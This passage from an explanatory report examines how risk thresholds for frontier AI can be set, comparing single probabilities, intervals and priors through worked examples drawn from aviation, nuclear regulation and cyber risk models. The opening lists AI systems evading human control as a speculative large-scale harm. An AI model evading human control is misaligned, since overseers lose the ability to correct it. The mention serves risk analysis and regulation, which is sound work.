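# Probability, intervals, belief functions and possibility theory for setting AI risk thresholds

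## How risk thresholds for frontier AI are set, and why the evidence is thin

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a defined harm that a rule allows. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. Since 2023, companies and governments have tried to set comparable limits for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. These limits are meant for large-scale harms: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons with a model's help and, more speculatively, AI systems evading human control.

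Anyone who applies a risk threshold needs an estimate to compare with it, and for frontier AI that estimate rests on little evidence. Mathematicians have developed several ways to express how likely something is when the evidence is poor. The most familiar is a single probability. An interval, or more generally a set of probabilities, only bounds the probability. Belief functions assign weight to ranges of outcomes without specifying how it divides within each range, and possibility theory grades how compatible each outcome is with present knowledge. These methods can give different results from the same evidence, so when a rule depends on whether a number is above or below a threshold, the choice of method may determine whether a company can release a model.

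### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A trigger is a condition that obliges someone to act once it is met, for example by adding safeguards or withholding a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a good reason to set triggers in advance, which is that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, but they did not specify what the thresholds should measure.

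A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer can estimate this number before building the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But training compute is only weakly linked to harm. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, developers have shifted computation from training to when the model is used, and training compute doesn't measure how people will distribute and adopt the model. The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold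 by the end of 2028.

Most writers therefore use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead defends compute as the primary trigger for a pause, because capability tests cannot address unknown failure modes. The argument has some force, since a test can only find a danger that somebody thought to test for. But a compute trigger achieves objectivity by leaving out any estimate of how likely harm is.

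Capability thresholds refer to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that provides clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Company frameworks usually work in two steps, which the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out. Evaluators first ask whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If so, the company then judges whether, with safeguards in place, it can deploy the model or train it further. This second step is a judgement about risk, though companies seldom put a number on it, and it combines the test results with the expected strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society.

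A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds "more principled than capability thresholds" but "more difficult to evaluate reliably". They are more principled because they concern the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may be set on an ability that turns out to be harmless. They also allow different dangers to be measured in the same unit. If a regulator limits expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological attacks to the same level, companies have reason to spend on safety where it saves the most lives. Capability thresholds for the two fields are drawn up separately, so they may correspond to quite different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

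Koessler and colleagues consider the poor quality of risk estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. They add that a numerical limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates, which is easy because the process is subjective. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but never determine them alone.

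Under this arrangement, somebody still has to state a probability, but at an earlier stage, when deciding how much biological skill in a model would push the risk past the limit. Koessler and colleagues propose making this decision with risk models, which map the pathways from a capability to a harm. The risk can be compared with the limit only if the branches of that map are assigned likelihoods.

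### The figures from aviation and nuclear power

Aviation has the best-known limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for makers of large aircraft, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition has to be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less.

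The figure has a history that is less exact than its nine zeros suggest. In the 1960s British officials who were certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They reckoned that roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the design of the aircraft's systems. Because nobody could practicably add up every hazard on an aircraft, they then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

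0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001

Two of the three inputs were rough guesses, but the Federal Aviation Administration justifies keeping the number by pointing to the safety record of aircraft since then. It also does not rely on the number alone. A calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is estimated to be. Under the agency's guidance, a manufacturer that cannot validate critical data should add extra conservatism or show that the conclusion holds across the full range of uncertainty.

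British nuclear regulation uses two thresholds for a member of the public's risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (1988) published this scheme after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps both figures in its current consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the draft has separate thresholds of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for a whole site.

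ONR wants operators to compare a realistic or best estimate with these lines, because the lines came from actual industrial data. This requires a best estimate that can be trusted, which may not exist. Under the draft, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself when knowledge of the risk is uncertain, and they may leave a very low risk alone only if the estimate is credible.

None of these numbers can be applied to AI unchanged. The time units differ, since aviation counts flight-hours and nuclear power counts years of operation. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months for AI, but mention that a biological weapon may take longer than that to develop. Tolerance for risk also differs. They cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. A regulator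 has to decide where to set the limit, which is a value judgment about lives, benefits and the cost of precaution, and separately how to express the estimate that is compared with it.

### Practice in 2026

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI. They found that developers mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, treating capability as a proxy for risk. This proxy captures whether a harm is possible, but it tends to leave out how likely the harm is and neglects circumstances outside the model, such as who might want to misuse the model. The reviewers argue that once a safeguard is no longer tied to a concrete harm scenario, its strength becomes hard to justify or calibrate.

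The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also describes the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or capability-based. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores frameworks partly on whether their risk tolerances are fully quantitative, with a probability and a severity for every risk. One company's framework scored 0% on this criterion. The company described severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk.

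Developers also apply their thresholds in different ways. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some stop a release when a threshold is crossed, while others set a series of thresholds, each of which brings in stricter safeguards. Many leave out a safety margin, the gap between the measured level and the limit that would allow for errors in the tests or later improvements in the model. This matters a good deal when comparing methods, because a margin is the simplest way to account for uncertainty without describing it.

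Much of current practice assesses marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. This is reasonable, since cyberattacks would happen without AI and a developer can hardly answer for all of them. But the baseline is hard to choose. Ziosi and colleagues report that the baselines in use include human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum records that Anthropic's initial assessments used the world of 2023 as a fixed baseline, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.

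If the baseline is updated to include models already on the market, total risk can rise unnoticed, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten models are released in turn and each adds 0.0003 to the yearly probability of some catastrophe. If each developer measures only the risk its own model adds to the updated baseline, all ten models stay below a limit of 0.001, but together they add about 0.003, three times the limit. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Forum warns that it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI.

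### Why the evidence is thin

The limit for aircraft started from an accident rate, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate one. The absence of catastrophes so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if all models were alike and each year of a model's use were an independent trial, ruling out a yearly probability of catastrophe above 0.001 per model with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A hundred models in use for three years would provide 300 model-years, a tenth of that.

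Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to draw on, so they estimate risk from the failure rates of components, which they know from experience. AI researchers have begun to use a similar method. Ziosi and colleagues describe work that breaks a cyberattack into steps, estimates how much a model helps with each, using benchmark scores as indicators, and combines the results into an overall figure. The structure is sound enough, but the inputs come largely from expert judgement because historical frequencies are lacking.

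Tests of the models themselves are plentiful by comparison, but they are an uncertain proxy for real use. Evaluators may underestimate a model by giving it fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Most tests examine a model in isolation, whereas harm would come about through people, institutions and other systems. Tests can also overestimate a model, since one that does well on a tidy benchmark may be of little help with a long and messy laboratory project.

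The likelihood of misuse is also hard to estimate because it depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, how able they are and whether they would turn to a model for help. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is split between governments, which hold intelligence on malicious actors, and companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them. Aviation has less of this problem because its risk management deals mainly with unintentional failures, such as metal fatigue, which don't adapt to inspections. Attackers can look for ways around a safeguard, so even a well-measured rate of past attempts may not hold for the next year.

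Finally, evidence about AI ages quickly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that models reach the top of the scale and their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, analysed an index that merges many benchmarks and found that the rate of improvement at the frontier rose by 90% in April 2024. Even a careful study of last year's model describes a different system from the current one, and by the time regulators have gathered enough experience with one generation, companies have deployed the next.

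A regulator could still demand a number. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" cannot be compared with a limit of 0.001. This problem explains much of the interest in other ways of expressing probability.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and additivity

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance variation and remains even for someone who fully understands the process. If everyone knew that a certain model had a 0.0002 probability of leading to a catastrophe each year, they still couldn't say whether one would happen next year, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If nobody knew whether the probability was 0.0002 or 0.002, that uncertainty would be epistemic. Unrepresentative tests and missing intelligence about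 attackers are epistemic gaps, although whether a given group ever makes an attempt may be partly a matter of chance.

Ordinary probability treats both kinds with the same rules. The most important here is additivity: when two events exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Let the probability that the year's first catastrophe comes from a biological attack be 0.0003, and the probability that it comes from a cyberattack 0.0005. Then the probability that it comes from one or the other is

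0.0003 + 0.0005 = 0.0008

If there is no other route to catastrophe, the probability of a year without one is 0.9992, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1.

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, so an assessor who lowers the probability of catastrophe must raise the probability of its absence by the same amount, even without evidence of safety. The assessor cannot leave some probability uncommitted to express ignorance. Non-additive measures drop this requirement. An assessor may give an event a support of 0.2 and its opposite a support of 0.5, leaving the remaining 0.3 uncommitted. With some other non-additive measures, the two values sum to more than 1.

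### A running example

The following case is hypothetical, and no regulator has proposed its numbers. It shows how each of the four methods works on the same material.

Suppose a company wants to release a model. Let p be the yearly probability that the released model leads to an event killing more than 50 people. The regulator must withhold the model if p is above the threshold θ = 0.001. This round figure is lenient, since ONR's threshold for unacceptable risk from accidents with 100 or more deaths is a hundred times lower. Nobody can observe p, so the regulator has to rely on evidence about it. This evidence comes in two versions, one crude and one graded.

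| Evidence | Statement about p | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | p lies between 0.0000001 and 0.01 | none given |
| Graded | p lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| Graded | p lies between 0.0000001 and 0.01 (the crude range) | 0.3 |
| Graded | nothing is known: p lies between 0 and 1 | 0.1 |

θ lies between one event in ten million years and one in a hundred years, a crude range that spans a factor of 100,000. The crude evidence gives no reason to treat any value in that range as more likely than another, or to treat all of them as equally likely.

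In the graded evidence, the weights sum to 1 and each range contains the one before it. Each weight applies to its range as a whole, so the evidence doesn't specify how the 0.6 is divided between values near 0.00001 and values near 0.0001. The last 0.1 covers the chance that the analysis missed something, such as a route to harm that nobody had modelled. The graded evidence is therefore more precise than the crude evidence in one respect, but it also allows for the possibility that the crude bounds are wrong.

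## The case for a single probability

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they are willing to assign one even when there is little evidence. A regulator who knows little about a model can still believe to some degree that it will lead to a catastrophe within a year. Bayesians argue that such degrees of belief should be single numbers that obey the ordinary rules of probability, including additivity.

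### The sure-loss argument

In the 1920s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti linked degrees of belief to bets. On this view, someone who believes a statement to degree 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. If a person's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can use those prices to offer a set of bets on which the person loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

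The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, gives the simplest case. Someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its opposite to degree 0.51 will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so this person spends $1.02 to get $1 and is certain to lose two cents.

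With thin evidence, the opposite mistake is more likely. Suppose the event in the earlier example is a catastrophe, with support of 0.2 for it and 0.5 for its opposite. If an assessor treats these as fair prices for $1 tickets, a bookmaker can buy both tickets from the assessor for 70 cents and collect $1 on whichever one wins. The assessor loses 30 cents whether or not the catastrophe happens.

The same trick works against someone who adds up the probabilities of exclusive events wrongly. Suppose an assessor prices a ticket on "the first catastrophe is biological" at 10 cents, one on "the first catastrophe is a cyberattack" at 20 cents, and one on "it is either of these" at 40 cents. The bookmaker sells the assessor the 40-cent ticket and buys the other two for 30 cents. If the 40-cent ticket wins, the assessor owes the same amount on one of the other two, so the assessor loses 10 cents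 whatever happens. Nobody can guarantee such a loss for a person whose prices follow the rules of probability.

In practice, regulators don't face bookmakers trying to exploit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument is cogent. Perhaps the most defensible reading is that the bets expose an inconsistency in the assessor's valuations. In the second example, the two tickets are together worth exactly a dollar, but the assessor has valued them at 70 cents.

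However, the argument assumes that the assessor will buy and sell at the same price. If an assessor would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket on catastrophe and sell one for no less than 50 cents, the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from them, even though their degree of belief is not a single number. Defenders of intervals emphasize this gap.

The argument also has nothing to do with accuracy. One assessor may put the yearly probability of catastrophe at 0.0000001 and another at 0.5, and no set of bets can guarantee either of them a loss as long as each assigns the remaining probability to no catastrophe.

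### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), based his argument on choices in general. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists the elements of his framework: possible states of the world, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and a person's preferences among the acts. For a regulator, the acts might be releasing a model and withholding it. The states would include "the model leads to a catastrophe" and "it does not", and the consequences would be lives lost or benefits forgone.

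Savage then placed conditions on the preferences. The first, as listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, is that they are complete and transitive, meaning the person can rank any two acts and the rankings never run in a circle. The second is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two safety plans would fail equally badly if a thief copied the model, the regulator should choose between them by comparing what happens when nobody steals it.

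Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet all his conditions, those preferences determine exactly one probability distribution over the states which, together with a scale of utility, gives the higher expected utility to whichever act the person prefers. Someone who would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B treats A as more likely, and comparing A with finely graded events narrows its probability down to a number. For example, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. A regulator who would rather stake a prize on ten heads than on a catastrophe within the year therefore treats the catastrophe as less likely than that, and so below the threshold θ = 0.001.

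John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's earlier theorem took probabilities as given and derived only utilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits Savage with deriving both, and so with justifying the use of subjective probabilities in statistics. As the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains, rational people don't have to calculate expected utility, only to choose as if they were maximising it.

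This "as if" is the basis for the claim that a decision must in the end treat p as some number. Let the benefit of releasing a model be B and the cost of a catastrophe C, measured in the same unit. Releasing the model is better when

B > p × C, that is, when p < B/C

If the benefit of releasing a model is a thousandth of the harm it might cause, a regulator who releases it acts as if p were below 0.001, and one who withholds it acts as if p were above 0.001, even if neither names a figure. Bayesians conclude that regulators should state the number so that others can check it and the next decision uses the same one.

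For one decision, this conclusion is too strong. Withholding a model shows only which side of 0.001 the regulator's probability is on. Inferring a precise number would require many consistent decisions with different stakes, and Savage's theorem assumes this consistency. A regulator with little evidence may be unable to rank some pairs of acts, which breaks the first condition. Many people also break the sure-thing principle when they don't know the odds, as Ellsberg's choices illustrate. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a LessWrong post, doubts that sure-loss arguments can justify the principle.

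### Ignorance as a distribution over p

A Bayesian who does not know p gives it a probability distribution, which is called a prior when it comes before some new piece of evidence. The probability of a catastrophe is then the mean of that distribution. If p is either 0.0002 or 0.002 and the assessor considers the two equally likely, the probability is

0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.0011

This is slightly above θ, although half of the weight lies well below it.

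The mean combines epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in one figure. This loses nothing for a bet on next year alone, because this assessor should pay the same price as someone who is certain that p is 0.0011. But a regulator may want to treat the two cases differently, and can do so by using an upper quantile such as the 95th percentile, the value that p has a 95% probability of being below. A rule that compares this value with θ includes a margin of safety that narrows as evidence accumulates. In the example, the 95th percentile is 0.002, twice the threshold.

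But an upper quantile is not always a stricter test than the mean, because it can miss an unlikely but very bad possibility. Suppose an assessor gives 96% of the weight to p = 0.0001 and 4% to p = 0.1. The 95th percentile is 0.0001, which passes easily, but the mean is about 0.004, four times the threshold.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lets AI developers check whether either the mean uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval is below the threshold. Uplift here is how much a model improves people's performance when they attempt a harmful task, which is a measured effect and not the probability of a catastrophe. If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend more testing with a larger sample. That is sensible for a trial with human participants, but a larger sample only reduces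 sampling error and doesn't help estimate how many people want to build a weapon.

A prior has one practical advantage over counting past events. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that someone who estimates probabilities only from observed frequencies may assign zero probability to a harm that has never occurred. A company could then keep its estimate at zero by collecting as little data as possible, which they call a form of "risk hacking". A Bayesian estimate stays above zero even when nobody has seen the event. However, Gasiola and colleagues also note that a Bayesian assessor can choose an upper quantile out of caution or a lower one to avoid regulation.

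### Risk models for AI-enabled cyberattacks

The most developed use of this approach for frontier AI comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method for turning test results into estimates of harm. It starts with scenarios, each defined by a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For each scenario the analysts estimate four quantities, which multiply:

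yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each of the four by 20%, the expected loss would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The probability of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps in sequence, such as gaining access, moving through the network and encrypting files. Analysts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one succeeded.

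Murray and colleagues first use incident data and case studies to estimate the figures for a world without useful AI. To check whether expert reviewers would notice mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the result comes from a single reviewer.

Experts then estimate how the figures change with AI. They judge how likely the attacker would be to complete a given step if a particular benchmark task were the hardest that a model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts revise their answers after a group discussion.

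A Bayesian network ties the estimates together. This is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow leads to a quantity whose probabilities depend on it. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every node from that expert's distributions and calculates the loss. Thousands of repetitions produce a distribution of the expected yearly loss, in which every expert has equal weight. (There are other ways to pool opinions, with different results.)

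Murray and colleagues considered sets of probabilities and belief functions for this last stage, and they acknowledge that such methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly. They chose precise probability mainly for convenience, because computing with the other methods can be demanding.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It estimated expected yearly losses in dollars, relative to a world without useful AI. The best models of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine.

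Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part, and each had to give about 50 estimates, with reasons, for this scenario alone. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from a language model playing five invented cybersecurity experts. Where both groups judged the same scenario, the humans expected a much larger increase in losses, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Their distribution was also so skewed by a few very bad possibilities that its mean lay above the middle half of the values.

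In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk, the simulated experts thought that current tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the typical value stays the same. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

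Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The results also can't be compared with θ, because they cover separate scenarios without adding up to a total risk, and they measure monetary losses, not the probability of an event that kills more than 50 people. The method could in principle produce a statement such as "a 5% probability of losses above $1 billion", but they warn that it probably underestimates the total when losses have a fat tail, and catastrophic losses are in that tail.

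A month later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley proposed Bayesian networks specifically for thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). They criticise the yes-or-no cut-offs in companies' frameworks and want developers to break each threshold into measurable variables and update the network as evidence arrives.

A small example shows what such a network does. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated, personalised phishing emails had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures for the rest, that 60% of the phishing emails sent to a company are of the automated kind, and that the company's filter lets through 30% of these and 10% of the others. The probability that a given email gets through and deceives its recipient is

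0.6 × 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.102

The analyst can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If an employee has clicked, the probability that the email was automated is 0.0972/0.102, or about 95%. To account for a better filter or a more persuasive model, the analyst changes one number and recalculates the results.

Jackson and colleagues present an illustrative network whose final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They concede that there is no standard method for converting test results into probabilities, and no objective data for validating a network for intolerable risks. Their proposal makes assumptions easier to inspect, but the numbers would still come largely from experts.

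### One range, three priors

The main objection to a single probability concerns cases where the assessor has almost no evidence. In the running example, the crude evidence shows only that p lies between 0.0000001 and 0.01. An old answer is the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to all alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes still relied on it in his 1921 theory of probability. The principle works well for the six faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity such as p, the assessor has to decide on which scale the alternatives are equally probable.

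Suppose the assessor treats every value of p from 0 to 0.01 as equally likely. Nine tenths of that range lies above the threshold θ = 0.001, so there is a 90% chance that p exceeds it. The mean of p is the midpoint, 0.005, which is also above the threshold, so the regulator must withhold the model.

Risk analysts often work in factors of ten, however, and someone used to that would spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of p. The crude range covers five factors of ten, and only one of them, from 0.001 to 0.01, lies above θ. The chance that p exceeds the threshold is now 20%, and the mean is

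(0.01 − 0.0000001) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0009

This is below θ, so the company may release the model. The two assessors have the same evidence, and both tried to add nothing to it.

Engineers also describe rare events by the average number of years between them, 1/p. On that scale the crude range runs from 100 to 10 million years, and spreading the probability evenly over it gives a very low estimate of the risk.

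| Even spread over | Chance that p exceeds θ | Mean of p | 95th percentile of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0095 |
| logarithm of p | 20% | 0.0009 | 0.0056 |
| years between events (1/p) | 0.009% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

The highest mean is more than 4,000 times the lowest. If the assessors used the 95th percentile instead, the first two would agree to withhold the model, but the third would still release it. The sure-loss argument can't resolve the disagreement either, because all three assessors obey the rules of probability.

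Even on the logarithmic scale, the verdict depends on the lower end of the range. If that were one in a million instead of one in ten million, the mean would rise to about 0.0011 and the verdict would change. Yet both lower limits are so far below the threshold that a regulator would hardly think of arguing about them.

### How far the Bayesian replies go

Many Bayesians would say that the example counts only against a principle they don't hold. For de Finetti and Savage, a prior expresses what a person actually believes, and real assessors are never completely ignorant, because they know something about past attacks, how hard weapons are to make, and the results of tests. A prior based on this knowledge avoids the arbitrary choice of scale, and it seems the right approach for ordinary cybercrime, where there are many incidents to learn from.

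It helps less with catastrophes. The graded evidence in the running example is much more informative than the crude range, but it leaves a weight of 0.1 on the possibility that the analysis missed something, in which case p could be anything from 0 to 1. If the assessor spreads each weight evenly over its range, the mean is about 0.05, fifty times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from that 0.1. If the assessor spreads the other two weights on the logarithmic scale, the model passes only if p averages less than about 0.007 in the cases where the analysis missed something. The verdict then depends on an average for cases about which, by assumption, nobody knows anything. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues set the corresponding term in their network to zero, which avoids the difficulty but means their models make no allowance for routes to harm that nobody thought of.

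Another reply is sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor repeats the calculation with several priors and reports all the results. Gasiola and colleagues recommend something close to this when they advise regulators to require estimates under more than one interpretation of probability. Such a requirement would make it harder for a company to present only the most convenient prior. Sensitivity analysis also settles some cases. If the crude range ended at 0.0005, for example, every prior on it would give a mean below θ. With the actual range, the verdict depends on the prior, and sensitivity analysis gives the regulator no rule for deciding what to do about that.

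Hierarchical models put a probability on the priors themselves. An assessor who is unsure whether to spread the probability evenly over p or over its logarithm can give each option a weight and average the results. With equal weights, the mean is about 0.003. A weight of only about 3% on the even spread over p is enough to push the mean above θ, so an assessor would have to be almost certain of the logarithmic scale to approve the AI model. Averaging is useful here because it gives a definite and rather cautious answer when the two priors lead to different decisions.

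But somebody has to choose the weights, which raises the same problem as choosing a prior. Hierarchical models work best with many similar cases, such as failure records from dozens of comparable power stations, because the data then show how much the cases vary and largely determine the weights. There is no comparable record of catastrophes from frontier AI. An assessor who cannot justify the weights can decline to average and keep every prior that the evidence allows, but will then no longer have a single probability.

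## The case for intervals and sets of probabilities

The three priors above led to different verdicts because each assessor added an assumption that wasn't in the evidence. Supporters of imprecise probability, the general name for methods that allow a range or a set of probabilities, would leave that assumption out. If the evidence shows only that p lies between two values, they think the assessor should report just that range.

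George Boole worked with bounds on probabilities as early as 1854. Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, traces sets of probabilities to a 1980 book by the philosopher Isaac Levi and the broader theory of imprecise probability to a 1991 book by the statistician Peter Walley. The risk analyst Scott Ferson and co-authors later turned these ideas into calculation methods for engineers.

### No more exact than the evidence

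Walley held that when there is little evidence about a claim, beliefs about it should be "indeterminate, and probability models imprecise, to reflect the lack of information". Elga (2010) quotes this passage in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* and argues for the opposite view.

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* describes two ways a person can fail to have an exact probability. The person may have no settled preference between betting on one event and betting on another, perhaps because information is missing or conflicting. Or the person may have an exact opinion but lack the time or technique to work it out. More careful questioning helps only in the second case. A regulator who doesn't know how many groups want to build a weapon is mostly in the first case.

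In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) gives a different reason, arguing that risk analysis for public health should be based on frequencies of harm and so should not include an analyst's personal beliefs, however well trained the analyst is. Walley reaches similar methods from the opposing view that probabilities are personal, so someone who rejects one argument may still accept the other.

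Ferson asked an email list of risk analysts for the product of two numbers, given only that one lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied multiplied the endpoints and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third proposed a probabilistic method, and most of these assumed that all values within each range were equally likely. That assumption makes central values of the product much more likely than extreme ones, and Ferson found nothing in the question to justify this.

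In *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) make a related complaint about environmental risk assessments. They argue that once an analyst expresses ignorance as a probability distribution, the calculation treats it exactly like measured variation, and later readers can't tell the two apart.

### Deriving the crude range

The majority on Ferson's list used interval arithmetic. For quantities that cannot be negative, the rule for multiplication is

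[a, b] × [c, d] = [a × c, b × d]

This rule produces the crude range in the running example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the regulator can bound the probability of each step but knows nothing more. The figures are invented.

| Step | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A capable attacker tries during the year | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The safeguards fail against that attempt | 0.01 | 0.1 |
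| The attempt then succeeds at scale | 0.001 | 1 |
| All three (p) | 0.0000001 | 0.01 |

The lower end is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 and the upper end is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1. The threshold θ = 0.001 lies inside the range, so the regulator needs another rule to decide.

If an assessor instead spreads probability evenly over each factor's range and treats the three factors as independent, the mean of p is about 0.0015, which is above θ, and p has only a 4% chance of being in the upper half of its range. Spreading probability evenly over each factor's logarithm gives a mean of about 0.0002, which is below θ. Breaking the problem into steps therefore hasn't removed the disagreement between priors. The interval avoids this disagreement because it doesn't specify how probability is distributed within the range.

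### Steps that may depend on each other

The multiplication above is valid only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.01 to 0.1 for safeguards must therefore be the chance that they fail when a capable attacker is trying to get past them. A company may instead have measured, for example, how often the safeguards have a serious gap in an average year, whether or not anyone attacks. That is a marginal probability, the probability of one event regardless of the others.

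Multiplying marginal probabilities assumes that the events are independent. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that without any such assumption

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities sum to more than 1 must overlap. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both happen is 0.0638 if they are independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.22 if nobody knows how they are related.

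With three events, the upper bound is the smallest of the three probabilities. If the figures in the running example are marginal, the upper end is therefore

min(0.1, 0.1, 1) = 0.1

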